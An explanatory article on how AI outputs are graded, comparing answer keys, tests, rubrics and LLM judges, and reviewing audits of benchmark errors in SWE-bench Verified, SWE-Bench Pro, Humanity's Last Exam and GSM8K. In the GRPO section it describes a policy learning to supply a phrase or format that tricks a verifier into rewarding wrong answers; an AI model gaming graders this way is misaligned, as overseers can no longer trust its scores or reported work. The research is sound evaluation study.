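# Fixed reference sources and grader judgement in scoring AI outputs

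## What is the choice between a fixed source and a grader's judgement?

Developers score an AI system's outputs to evaluate how good the system is and to train it. Training uses the scores as rewards, making the system more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well.

Whoever sets up the scoring must decide whether a fixed source or the grader's judgement ultimately determines the score. A fixed source is a reference that the designers name before grading starts, such as an answer key, a suite of software tests or a database. The grader may be a human expert or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output). Most scoring setups used in practice combine a fixed source with the grader's judgement, so it matters how much the source and the instructions leave for the grader to decide. This is the grader's discretion, a term that Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025),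 in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, borrowed from legal writing about judges.

### One answer, several verdicts

SelfAware, a set of test questions from 2023, includes the question "What is the most populated country in the world?" and has China as its stored answer. Jiang, Chang and colleagues point out in *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) that the right answer is now India. They found that between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions in five popular benchmarks had outdated answers by July 2025. Suppose a model answers "India".

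A program that checks for an exact match compares "India" with "China" and returns zero. (Had the model written "India, which overtook China", a looser program that looks for the stored word anywhere in the output would have marked it correct, by accident.)

An LLM judge told to follow the reference should also return zero. The judge prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) includes the line "Don't verify the correctness of the answer by yourself", and the one in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) includes "DO NOT QUESTION THE GROUND TRUTH ANSWER". But Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found that many judges override a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training, so a judge might still accept "India".

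A third set-up treats the reference as one example of a good answer. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the judge sees two candidate outputs and picks the one closer to the reference in quality and content, while still attending to the original instruction. If the candidates are "India" and "China", "China" is closer to the reference in content, but "India" is the better answer to the question. The judge has to use its discretion to choose between them, because its instructions don't rank the two criteria.

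An expert with no reference marks "India" correct, provided the expert's own knowledge is up to date.

The arrangements in use differ in how much the designers fix before the first output arrives:

| Arrangement | What the designers fix beforehand | What the grader still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The answer, and the forms of it that count | Nothing |
| Executable tests | Inputs, and the results a program must produce | Nothing |
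| Reference plus judge | The answer | Whether the output means the same thing |
| Rubric plus judge | The criteria, often with weights | Whether the output meets each criterion |
| Free judgement | At most a general instruction, such as "pick the better response" | The criteria, their weights and the verdict |

Executable tests are less strict than exact match, since any program that behaves correctly passes, however it is written. But they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

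A rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, is less like a fixed source than it looks. It fixes what the grader must look for, but the grader still has to decide whether a given output has it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes cases in which experts and an LLM judge used the same rubric to mark the same students' mathematical work. The experts held to the milestones that the rubric required, while the judge tended to be lenient when a solution followed a plausible path or reached the right conclusion. In two of the cases, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a score, so it differed from the experts over how many marks to deduct for the error.

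An accuracy figure depends on both the model and the scoring rule, so a reader needs to know both, and changing the rule can reorder a league table. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, scored the same answers from twelve models to 406 questions on Indian financial regulation, once by strict string matching and once by an LLM judge from a model family outside the twelve. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% under strict matching and from 87% to 95% under the judge. Only one model held the same rank under both. The rank correlation was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with twelve models, so the two rankings showed no visible relation, but there is no evidence that they were reversed. Some of the disagreement comes purely from formatting. For example, a model that writes "19,000 crore" where the key has "Rs. 19,000 crore" gets no credit under strict matching.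 Pall does not conclude that the judge is right and the string matcher wrong. Strict matching is the relevant measure when another program will read the output and fail on an unexpected format.

### Errors, agreement and chance

A grader can pass a bad output, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. The "India" answer under exact match is a false negative.

Whether a grader's verdict is an error depends on the verdict the designers intended, which may differ from the one the answer key gives. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of graders used in training, Gupta and Joshi (2026) write r* for the intended score and r̃ for the score the grader gives. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that r̃ = 1 when r* = 0, and the false negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that r̃ = 0 when r* = 1. Choosing r* is itself a judgement. If the designers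 want valid reasoning and the grader checks only the final answer, a right answer that rests on faulty steps is a false positive. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study in the survey measured 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for an LLM judge.

Nobody has the intended verdict to hand for every output, so researchers often compare graders with each other instead. The simplest measure is the share of outputs on which two graders agree. Two graders who label at random will also agree some of the time, however, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

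κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and disagree on the other 3, so pₒ is 0.85. The first calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the second calls 45% abnormal, so pₑ is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

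The same 85% can come with a much lower kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 LLM judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, it found 85% agreement but a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement is unlikely to explain the whole drop. These figures imply a chance agreement (pₑ) of 0.71, but the paper describes the labels as balanced, which should put it at a half or lower. The 85% also excludes comparisons that the human graders called ties, which probably account for much of the disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, provides a cleaner example, citing a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. It also shows that agreement depends on what the judge is compared with. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority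 of experts only 51% of the time.

Kappa can be unstable when nearly all outputs deserve the same label, and this weakness matters most in safety work. Suppose two graders each flag 3 outputs in 100 as unsafe, but never the same ones. They agree on 94 outputs, yet kappa is slightly below zero. The low figure is appropriate here, because they agree on none of the flagged outputs. But with so few flags, one or two shared ones would raise kappa a great deal. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected measures.

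High agreement does not make a grader correct, even when the grader is agreeing with itself. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish repeatability, where one observer gives the same verdict on the same case twice, from reproducibility, where different observers give the same verdict. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but worthless. Norman and colleagues found two LLM judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose repeatability exceeded 0.95 although both had a marked preference for answers based on their position in the prompt. When each pair appeared in both orders, the first position's share of wins differed from one half by 0.19 and 0.13 for the two judges.

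Agreement between different judges can mislead in a similar way. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM judges and three human examiners marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Average agreement between pairs of LLM judges, measured by a kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.71, about one and a half times the human figure. Most of the gap came from three answers to one question, on a point the exam regulations don't cover. Without those three, the two panels were about equally consistent. The models' closer agreement on those answers doesn't show that they were more accurate, because the regulations gave no right answer. The sample is tiny, and one of the three examiners accounts for much of the human disagreement, but the pattern is what one would expect if graders start to use their own discretion where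 the written rules don't settle the mark.

### Why training asks more of a grader

A grading error in an evaluation distorts the reported results. It may not change the ranking if it affects every system equally, and researchers who discover it can regrade the stored outputs. In training, a grading error affects the system that produced the output, because the system learns from the grades.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, illustrates the mechanism. The policy, which is the model in training, produces several responses to one prompt, and a verifier (the program, test suite or judge that checks correctness) scores each 0 or 1. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the policy produces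 eight wrong responses to a hard problem, but one ends with a phrase that causes the verifier to score it 1. The mean is 1/8 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that response gets +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A wrong answer has therefore received the highest value the formula can give any response in a group of eight. In an evaluation, the same error would raise the average score on that problem by 1/8.

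Whether this does lasting damage depends on whether the policy can produce the error again. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if, given whether the response is good, the error doesn't depend on the response's content. Such errors weaken the training signal by a factor of J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. If the MATH-500 errors above were all random, J would be about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the LLM judge, and training would mostly just be slower with the judge. Some models tolerate many such errors. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards, though Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. If a false positive depends on a phrase or a format, however, the policy can learn to supply it, and training becomes in effect a search for the grader's mistakes.

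An error rate measured on a fixed sample of outputs is a weaker guarantee in training than in evaluation, because the outputs change as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That measurement was made outside reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect during training is still unknown. It suggests, though, that training and evaluation may call for different graders. An evaluator can tolerate a few errors in both directions if they do not favour one system. For training, it may be reasonable to prefer a checker that rejects many good outputs, if the bad outputs it accepts are hard for the model to find.

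### Rules and standards

Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule's content is set before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an "excessive" speed, gets its content afterwards, when someone decides each case. In grading, an answer key is a rule and "pick the more helpful response" is a standard.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to work out what the standard requires of them, and the adjudicator has to do so again in each case. A rule is written once but saves money each time it is used, so the argument for a rule is stronger the more often similar cases come up.

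An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to grading. Suppose an answer key takes 200 hours to write and no time to apply, while a page of guidance for experts takes 10 hours to write and each expert verdict takes a quarter of an hour. The key saves time overall after 190 ÷ 0.25 = 760 outputs. An evaluation that puts 500 questions to twelve models produces 6,000 outputs, and a training run produces far more. It matters just as much that the cases be similar. A key for 500 exam questions is of no use for a request that a user makes once, in words nobody foresaw, and writing a separate rule for each such request would take more time than it saved.

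LLM judges have made applying a standard nearly as cheap as applying a rule. At the prices Norman and colleagues list for April 2026, between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens, having a judge read a question and answer totalling 2,000 tokens costs a cent or less. The expensive part is now checking whether the judge applies the standard well, which requires human labels, and new ones whenever the judge or the outputs change.

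Kaplow's second argument is that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is settled only later. This benefits a legislator with a good rule, but in training it can also do harm, because the policy's outputs come to fit a rule's gaps as readily as its purpose. A standard has the same problem if the same LLM judge applies it thousands of times, because the judge's scoring patterns then become regular enough for the policy to learn.

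Kaplow also distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether its content is set before or after the act. A rubric with forty criteria is detailed, but if they are criteria like "explains the risks clearly", the grader still decides most of its content at grading time. The stored answer "China" is simple and fixed in advance. A slightly more detailed rule, "the country that ranks first in the latest United Nations population estimates", would also have required no judgement from the grader, and "India" would have been correct under it.

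## How often is the fixed source wrong or too narrow?

Fixed sources contain enough errors to change what a score means. Auditors have found faults in at least 16% of the tasks in one leading coding benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and in about 30% of those in the benchmark its developer recommended instead. Roughly a quarter of the questions in a well-known exam for AI models seem to have needed new wording or a new answer. Most of these faults were there from the start, unlike the answer "China", which became outdated. A source can also mislead even when all its answers are correct.

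### Four faults

The simplest fault is a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a word problem about 14 bags with 28 cookies in them. It asks how many bags of cookies there are, but the stored answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. A model that answers 14 is therefore marked wrong, and one that misreads the question and answers 2 is marked right.

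A question can also be ambiguous while the key holds only one answer. A problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, starts with ten stalls of cows and later mentions "the twenty stalls", so the solver has to guess which number the author meant. The same thing happens when a task is perfectly clear but has many good answers. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, looked at 1,730 cases in which a version of GPT-4o had corrected a learner's English differently from the reference. Two LLM judges compared each correction with the reference, and human annotators settled the cases on which the judges disagreed. The model's version was better in 36% of cases, the reference in 26%, and the two were equally good in 38%. Penalising every departure from the reference would therefore have been a mistake about three times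 in four. (The LLM judges matched human experts only 82% of the time, so the figure is approximate.)

Some checks require details that the task never states. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe a question about the price of some popsicles and ice cream. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question had two decimal places.

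Other checks let incomplete work pass. If a task asks for two changes to a program and the tests cover only one, a model that makes just that change gets full marks. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a patch can also pass every test for its task and still introduce bugs elsewhere.

Lenient checks are harder to find than the other faults, because accepting bad work raises the score and gives nobody a reason to investigate. When a source rejects good work, strong models fail a task they should pass, and someone may look into it.

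### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a codebase and a real issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a code change without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of those tests fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The others already pass and should keep passing, to show that the change broke nothing.

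OpenAI knew that some of these tasks were unfair. In 2024 it had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of leading models then used it as a standard measure of progress in coding. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many faults had survived the review.

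For the new audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found material faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that was missing from the task description. Another 5.1% had other faults.

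One task, from the code-checking tool pylint, requires diagrams that show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different name crashes before the tests run. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original programmer fixed three issues together and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model mentions only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

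The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed. Unfair tests are one cause of such failures, so they were overrepresented in the sample. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Overly strict tests are probably uncommon among those, since o3 repeatedly passed them. Lenient tests may be common there, because they make tasks easier to pass and so less likely to be selected for the audit.

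Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved, and judged 14 (35%) faulty. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five systems had solved gives 10%.

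The likeliest explanation for OpenAI's much higher figure is that its reviewers noticed more faults, with six or more engineers on each task. The choice of tasks does not explain the difference. Brand and Denain drew theirs from tasks that no system had solved, where faults should be most common, yet they found a lower rate than OpenAI did in a less extreme group. They also say they judged strictly to get an upper bound.

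Both figures depend on judgement about what counts as a fault. In one task, the issue mentions a failure with negative hours, while the tests also cover negative minutes. Brand and Denain counted this task as faulty, but a competent engineer might well have handled the minutes too. Brand and Denain acknowledge that a looser standard would put their estimate closer to 5%.

### Broken tasks that models pass

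In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July, after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied the failed attempts, and then a researcher made the final decision. This classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the filter's analysis. They classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI puts the share at about 30%. The 445 unflagged tasks did not get either review, so the true share could be higher.

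Over eight months, the best pass rate on the same 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, some tasks must be both:

0.30 + 0.803 − 1 = 0.103

The model therefore passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total. At a pass rate of 80.3%, it failed 144 tasks. Even if all 144 were broken, it would still have passed 56 broken tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. If any of the tasks it failed were sound, it passed even more broken ones.

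Lenient tests explain part of this, because a task also counts as broken if its tests let incomplete work through. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, or about 30. If the model passed all of these tasks, they would account for somewhat more than half of the minimum overlap on the agents' count and about two thirds on the engineers'. Lenient tests could explain more if they were a secondary fault in other tasks, since the engineers often gave one task several labels.

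The other passes must have come from tasks where the tests or the instructions were unfair. Some of these tasks may be less flawed than their labels suggest. A test that requires a specific function name is unfair, for example, but a model may still choose the right name by following the naming conventions of the surrounding code. Some of the labels are probably wrong too, since the agents and the engineers disagreed about dozens of tasks.

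A model may also have seen the original solution in training. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model it tested could reproduce a complete original fix. But Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since added footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-Bench Pro scores.

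SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark, is a cleaner test because hardly any of the faults OpenAI found in it were lenient checks. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a technology site, attributes the 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and lists the same model at 95% on SWE-bench Verified. That score means the model failed 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty. About 75 of the 82 had tests that were too strict or that covered unmentioned behaviour, so leniency can't explain most of those passes. The remaining explanations are that the model remembered the tasks, guessed well, or passed tasks that had been wrongly labelled faulty.

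Data on individual tasks would help separate these explanations. If leniency is the main cause on SWE-Bench Pro, models should pass tasks with lenient tests far more often than tasks with overly strict tests. If memory matters most, they should do better on unfair tasks whose solutions have been public for longer. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its labels for each task, so outsiders can't make either comparison.

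### Humanity's Last Exam

Answer keys written by specialists have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) re-examined all of them in *HLE-Verified*. They confirmed 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, which flagged questions where the models' answers differed sharply from the key. Internal experts made the final decision and kept a question unchanged only if they had positive reason to think it was sound. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty questions, models suggested others, and the internal experts chose or combined them. They classed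 a question as unresolved if experts still disagreed or if they lacked the knowledge to settle it.

Many repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so the 73% can't be read as the share of the exam that was wrong. Comparing two gains in accuracy gives a better estimate. After the repairs, models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer changed, and 7 to 10 points higher on average on the full exam. The gain on the full exam was about a quarter of the gain on the changed questions, so those questions must make up about a quarter of the exam.

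One of the key's wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The key gave a figure below 1 because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences, but the question was about the theoretical rate, which is exactly 1.

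Experts could settle the answers more often in some fields than in others. Among the questions that failed the first stage, the reviewers found that 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were definitely wrong. They could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities, mostly because they could not decide whether an answer was right or wrong. An answer key in those fields can rest on a single author's opinion even when it looks as definite as one in mathematics.

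The repairs may slightly favour the models. The evidence included suggestions from models, and an error in the key is much less likely to be noticed when the models agree with it. However, the experts made the final decisions and did not treat the models' answers as proof.

### Finding errors without rereading everything

Few benchmark developers have the resources to review every question, as Alibaba did. Vendrow and colleagues reduced the work on samples from fifteen older benchmarks by giving each question to several leading models and reading only the questions on which at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and discarded badly written questions. In VQA v2.0, which asks about photographs, they discarded 352 of the 600 sampled questions, including one that asked whether a baby had socks on, although the picture did not show whether it did. The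 method misses any faulty question on which every model gives the answer in the key.

Truong and colleagues, at Stanford, looked for suspicious patterns in the scores themselves. Developers usually summarise a model by its average score. If that average captures everything a benchmark can reveal about a model's ability, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must have the form

P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

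where θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Stronger models should then do better on every question, and models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other right too. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, something may be wrong with the question.

The Stanford group ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how badly they broke this pattern and gave the top 50 in each to experts. In the worst benchmark, 42 of the 50 were faulty. In GSM8K, the expert found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

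The statistics only identify questions that may be faulty. A sound question can also break the pattern if it tests a different skill from the rest. A question that every model passes gives no signal, so this method, too, misses lenient checks. It also needs many different models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

In another test, OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K, along with the stored answers and some sample responses from models. About 30 questions were faulty, and 98% of o1's warnings were correct. In about 28 of the 30, the fault was in the grading program, not the question or the stored answer. The program took the last number in a response as the final answer, and it treated "15.0" as different from "15". Errors of this kind are the easiest to fix, since one change to the program corrects them all.

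### Why errors matter more near the ceiling

A 5% error rate in the answer key hardly affects how to read a score of 50%, but it accounts for most of the 6 points missing from a score of 94%. Suppose the key rejects correct answers on 5% of the questions, and no model passes those questions by luck. A model that would score *a* under a perfect key then scores 0.95 × *a*.

| Accuracy under a perfect key | Measured score | Share of failures caused by the key |
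|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 49% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 83% |

Progress also becomes hard to see. When a model's true accuracy improves from 98% to 99%, its errors halve, but its measured failures fall only from 6.9% to 5.95%, about a seventh.

Vendrow and colleagues found this effect in practice. For most of their fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the failures of the best models of January 2025. In their sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, 27 were faulty, but a model with the typical score of 95% would have failed only 15. As with the coding benchmarks, models must have passed some of the faulty questions, perhaps by reading an ambiguous question as its author did.

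On the cleaned questions, most models still fell short of a perfect score on most of the benchmarks. One question described someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asked what "it" was. Most of the models chose the pen rather than the coffee. Developers had missed real mistakes like this because they often assume that once scores level off near the top, all the remaining failures are errors in the answer key, and they move on to a harder benchmark.

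### Do the errors leave rankings intact?

If a flawed key affects every model alike, the ranking is still correct even if the scores are too low. This is the case in the table above, where every model loses the same 5% of its correct answers. The ranking can be wrong if some models are better than others at passing faulty questions for reasons unrelated to skill.

Repairing the errors in Humanity's Last Exam broke one tie but otherwise left the full-exam ranking unchanged for the seven models listed by Zhai and colleagues. Some of the gaps between models did change. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from second to third. The original errors had therefore favoured some models over others, but the models' scores on the rest of the exam were far enough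 apart to keep the overall order the same.

The result was different for GSM8K because the leading models were only a few questions apart. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 scored third-lowest of the models compared on the original questions, and second-highest after Vendrow and colleagues revised them. Truong and colleagues don't explain why this model gained so much. But when each model fails only a few per cent of the questions, and faulty questions account for many of those failures, a model's rank depends largely on how often it happens to give the stored answer to a faulty question.

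Memorisation makes the problem worse in coding. OpenAI found evidence that models trained on a task were more likely to pass it, because they had memorised details missing from the task description. If two models were equally skilled, the one with more exposure to the original code would rank higher, and unfair tests would widen the gap. Strict formats can also change how models rank, as in Pall's comparison.

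A correct ranking isn't enough for decisions that depend on the level of a score. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to help judge whether a model is capable enough to require extra safeguards before release. If the tests reject working solutions, the model will look less capable than it is.

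## What do human graders catch, and how far do they agree?

Human graders who know a piece of work well notice faults that fixed sources, such as tests, don't cover. When the maintainers of three software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed their tests, they rejected more than half. But they also rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their projects had accepted. Human graders also disagree with each other, for reasons that call for different remedies.

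### What maintainers find in code that passes its tests

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the study of maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project. METR recruited four maintainers, two from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply tasks to SWE-bench Verified, and the study covered 95 of its 500 issues.

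The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The reviews took place on GitHub, as usual, but METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. For each one, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far it had got towards an acceptable patch, from 0 to 100%. They worked without the automatic checks that usually run on a new change. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because it had not prompted the models to write any.

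Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the issue at all, although every test passed.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. The maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the main problem. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On many issues where the older model had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches passed and fell short only on code quality, which raised its test score but not its acceptance rate.

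### Dividing by the human baseline

METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that human programmers had written and the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers, who again did not know the source, accepted only 68% of them. METR took 68% as the score these reviewers give good work, so it divided each model's merge rate by that figure. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores needed no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

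Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24 points higher than the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points. Together, these two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%:

58 − 23 = 35

58 − (23 ÷ 0.68) = 24

Dividing the maintainers' acceptance rate by 68% assumes that they accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging, whoever wrote them, and none of the patches that don't. The second assumption is doubtful. If q is the share of test-passing patches that deserve merging, and f is the chance that a maintainer accepts one that doesn't, the acceptance rate is 0.68q + f(1 − q). The maintainers accepted about 40% of the test-passing patches, so q is about 58% if f is zero. If maintainers are ever too lenient, that estimate is too high. For example,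 q is 52% if f is 10%.

The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Sampling error alone puts it anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would make the gap 16 to 30 points. METR's published margins don't include this error, so although the gap is real, its size is less certain than the standard error indicates.

Maintainers may have rejected code that their own project had merged because the project's standards had changed since, or because the original reviewer knew things about the patch that the new one did not. The progress estimates suggest that most of these disagreements were about finishing touches. The maintainers judged 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable one. When METR counted AI patches as successes at that lower bar, the unadjusted gap fell from 35 points to 24. About a third of the gap therefore depended on how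 strictly the maintainers judged nearly finished patches, and the rest came from patches that needed more work.

The 68% measures how often a reviewer's decision today matched the project's original decision to accept a patch. It does not measure how often two maintainers agree, because METR had one maintainer review each patch. Nobody knows how many of the projects' rejected patches these reviewers would have accepted.

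METR does not read the results as a limit on what the models can do, because a human contributor whose patch is rejected gets comments and tries again, but the models had one attempt. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old. METR found some sign that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR kept only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a widening gap.

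### Why METR found so few unfair tests

The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI's engineers found material faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks they audited in the same benchmark.

Most of the difference comes from the samples. OpenAI's sample consisted of tasks that a strong model often failed, so unfair tests were overrepresented. METR pooled failures from several models, some much weaker, and weak models often fail fair tests because their patches are wrong.

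The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, and METR asked whether they had rejected one. So only OpenAI counts a fault when a task has an unfair test but the model's patch is wrong anyway. METR's reviewers probably also rejected some valid patches, since they turned down a third of the human ones. Dividing by 0.68 again would raise the 3.7% to about 5%. With only 27 issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

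OpenAI's sample is the better guide for a leading model today, because unfair tests probably cause a large share of the model's few failures. A failed test is still good evidence of a bad patch when the model is weak.

### When annotators go against the principles

The annotators whose choices train chatbots often have much less in common than maintainers of the same project, who share a codebase and a set of conventions. In a typical task, annotators see two responses and choose the better one, with little further instruction. Buyl and colleagues measured how often such choices go against principles one might expect the annotators to follow.

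They used two sets of human preferences about safety, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and a dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. They also took 21 principles from an earlier project, among them that an AI should be helpful, should not endorse cruelty and should protect free speech. For each pair of responses and each principle, GPT-4o chose the response that followed the principle better, or neither. Every pair then falls into one of three classes:

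- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

In a consensus, the principles settle the choice. In a conflict, the annotator has to decide which principle matters more. For example, "Take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "See a doctor", but the second answer better follows a principle of referring people to experts. Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of the pairs. Under indifference, the principles offer no guidance.

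Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. An annotator's arbitrariness is

(consensus pairs where the annotator chose the disfavoured response) ÷ (consensus pairs where the annotator had a preference)

For the human annotators, this was 28.9% on HH-RLHF. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 14.4% for general preferences, 14.0% for which response was safer, and 20.0% for which was more helpful.

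The weak point is the reliance on GPT-4o, because if it misjudges what a principle favours, an annotator who follows the principle faithfully will look arbitrary. When GPT-4o was the annotator, its arbitrariness was below 1%, as expected when a model is compared with its own opinions. Other companies' models provide a rough test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases on HH-RLHF and 6.9% on PKU-SafeRLHF, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 15.6% and 7.7%.

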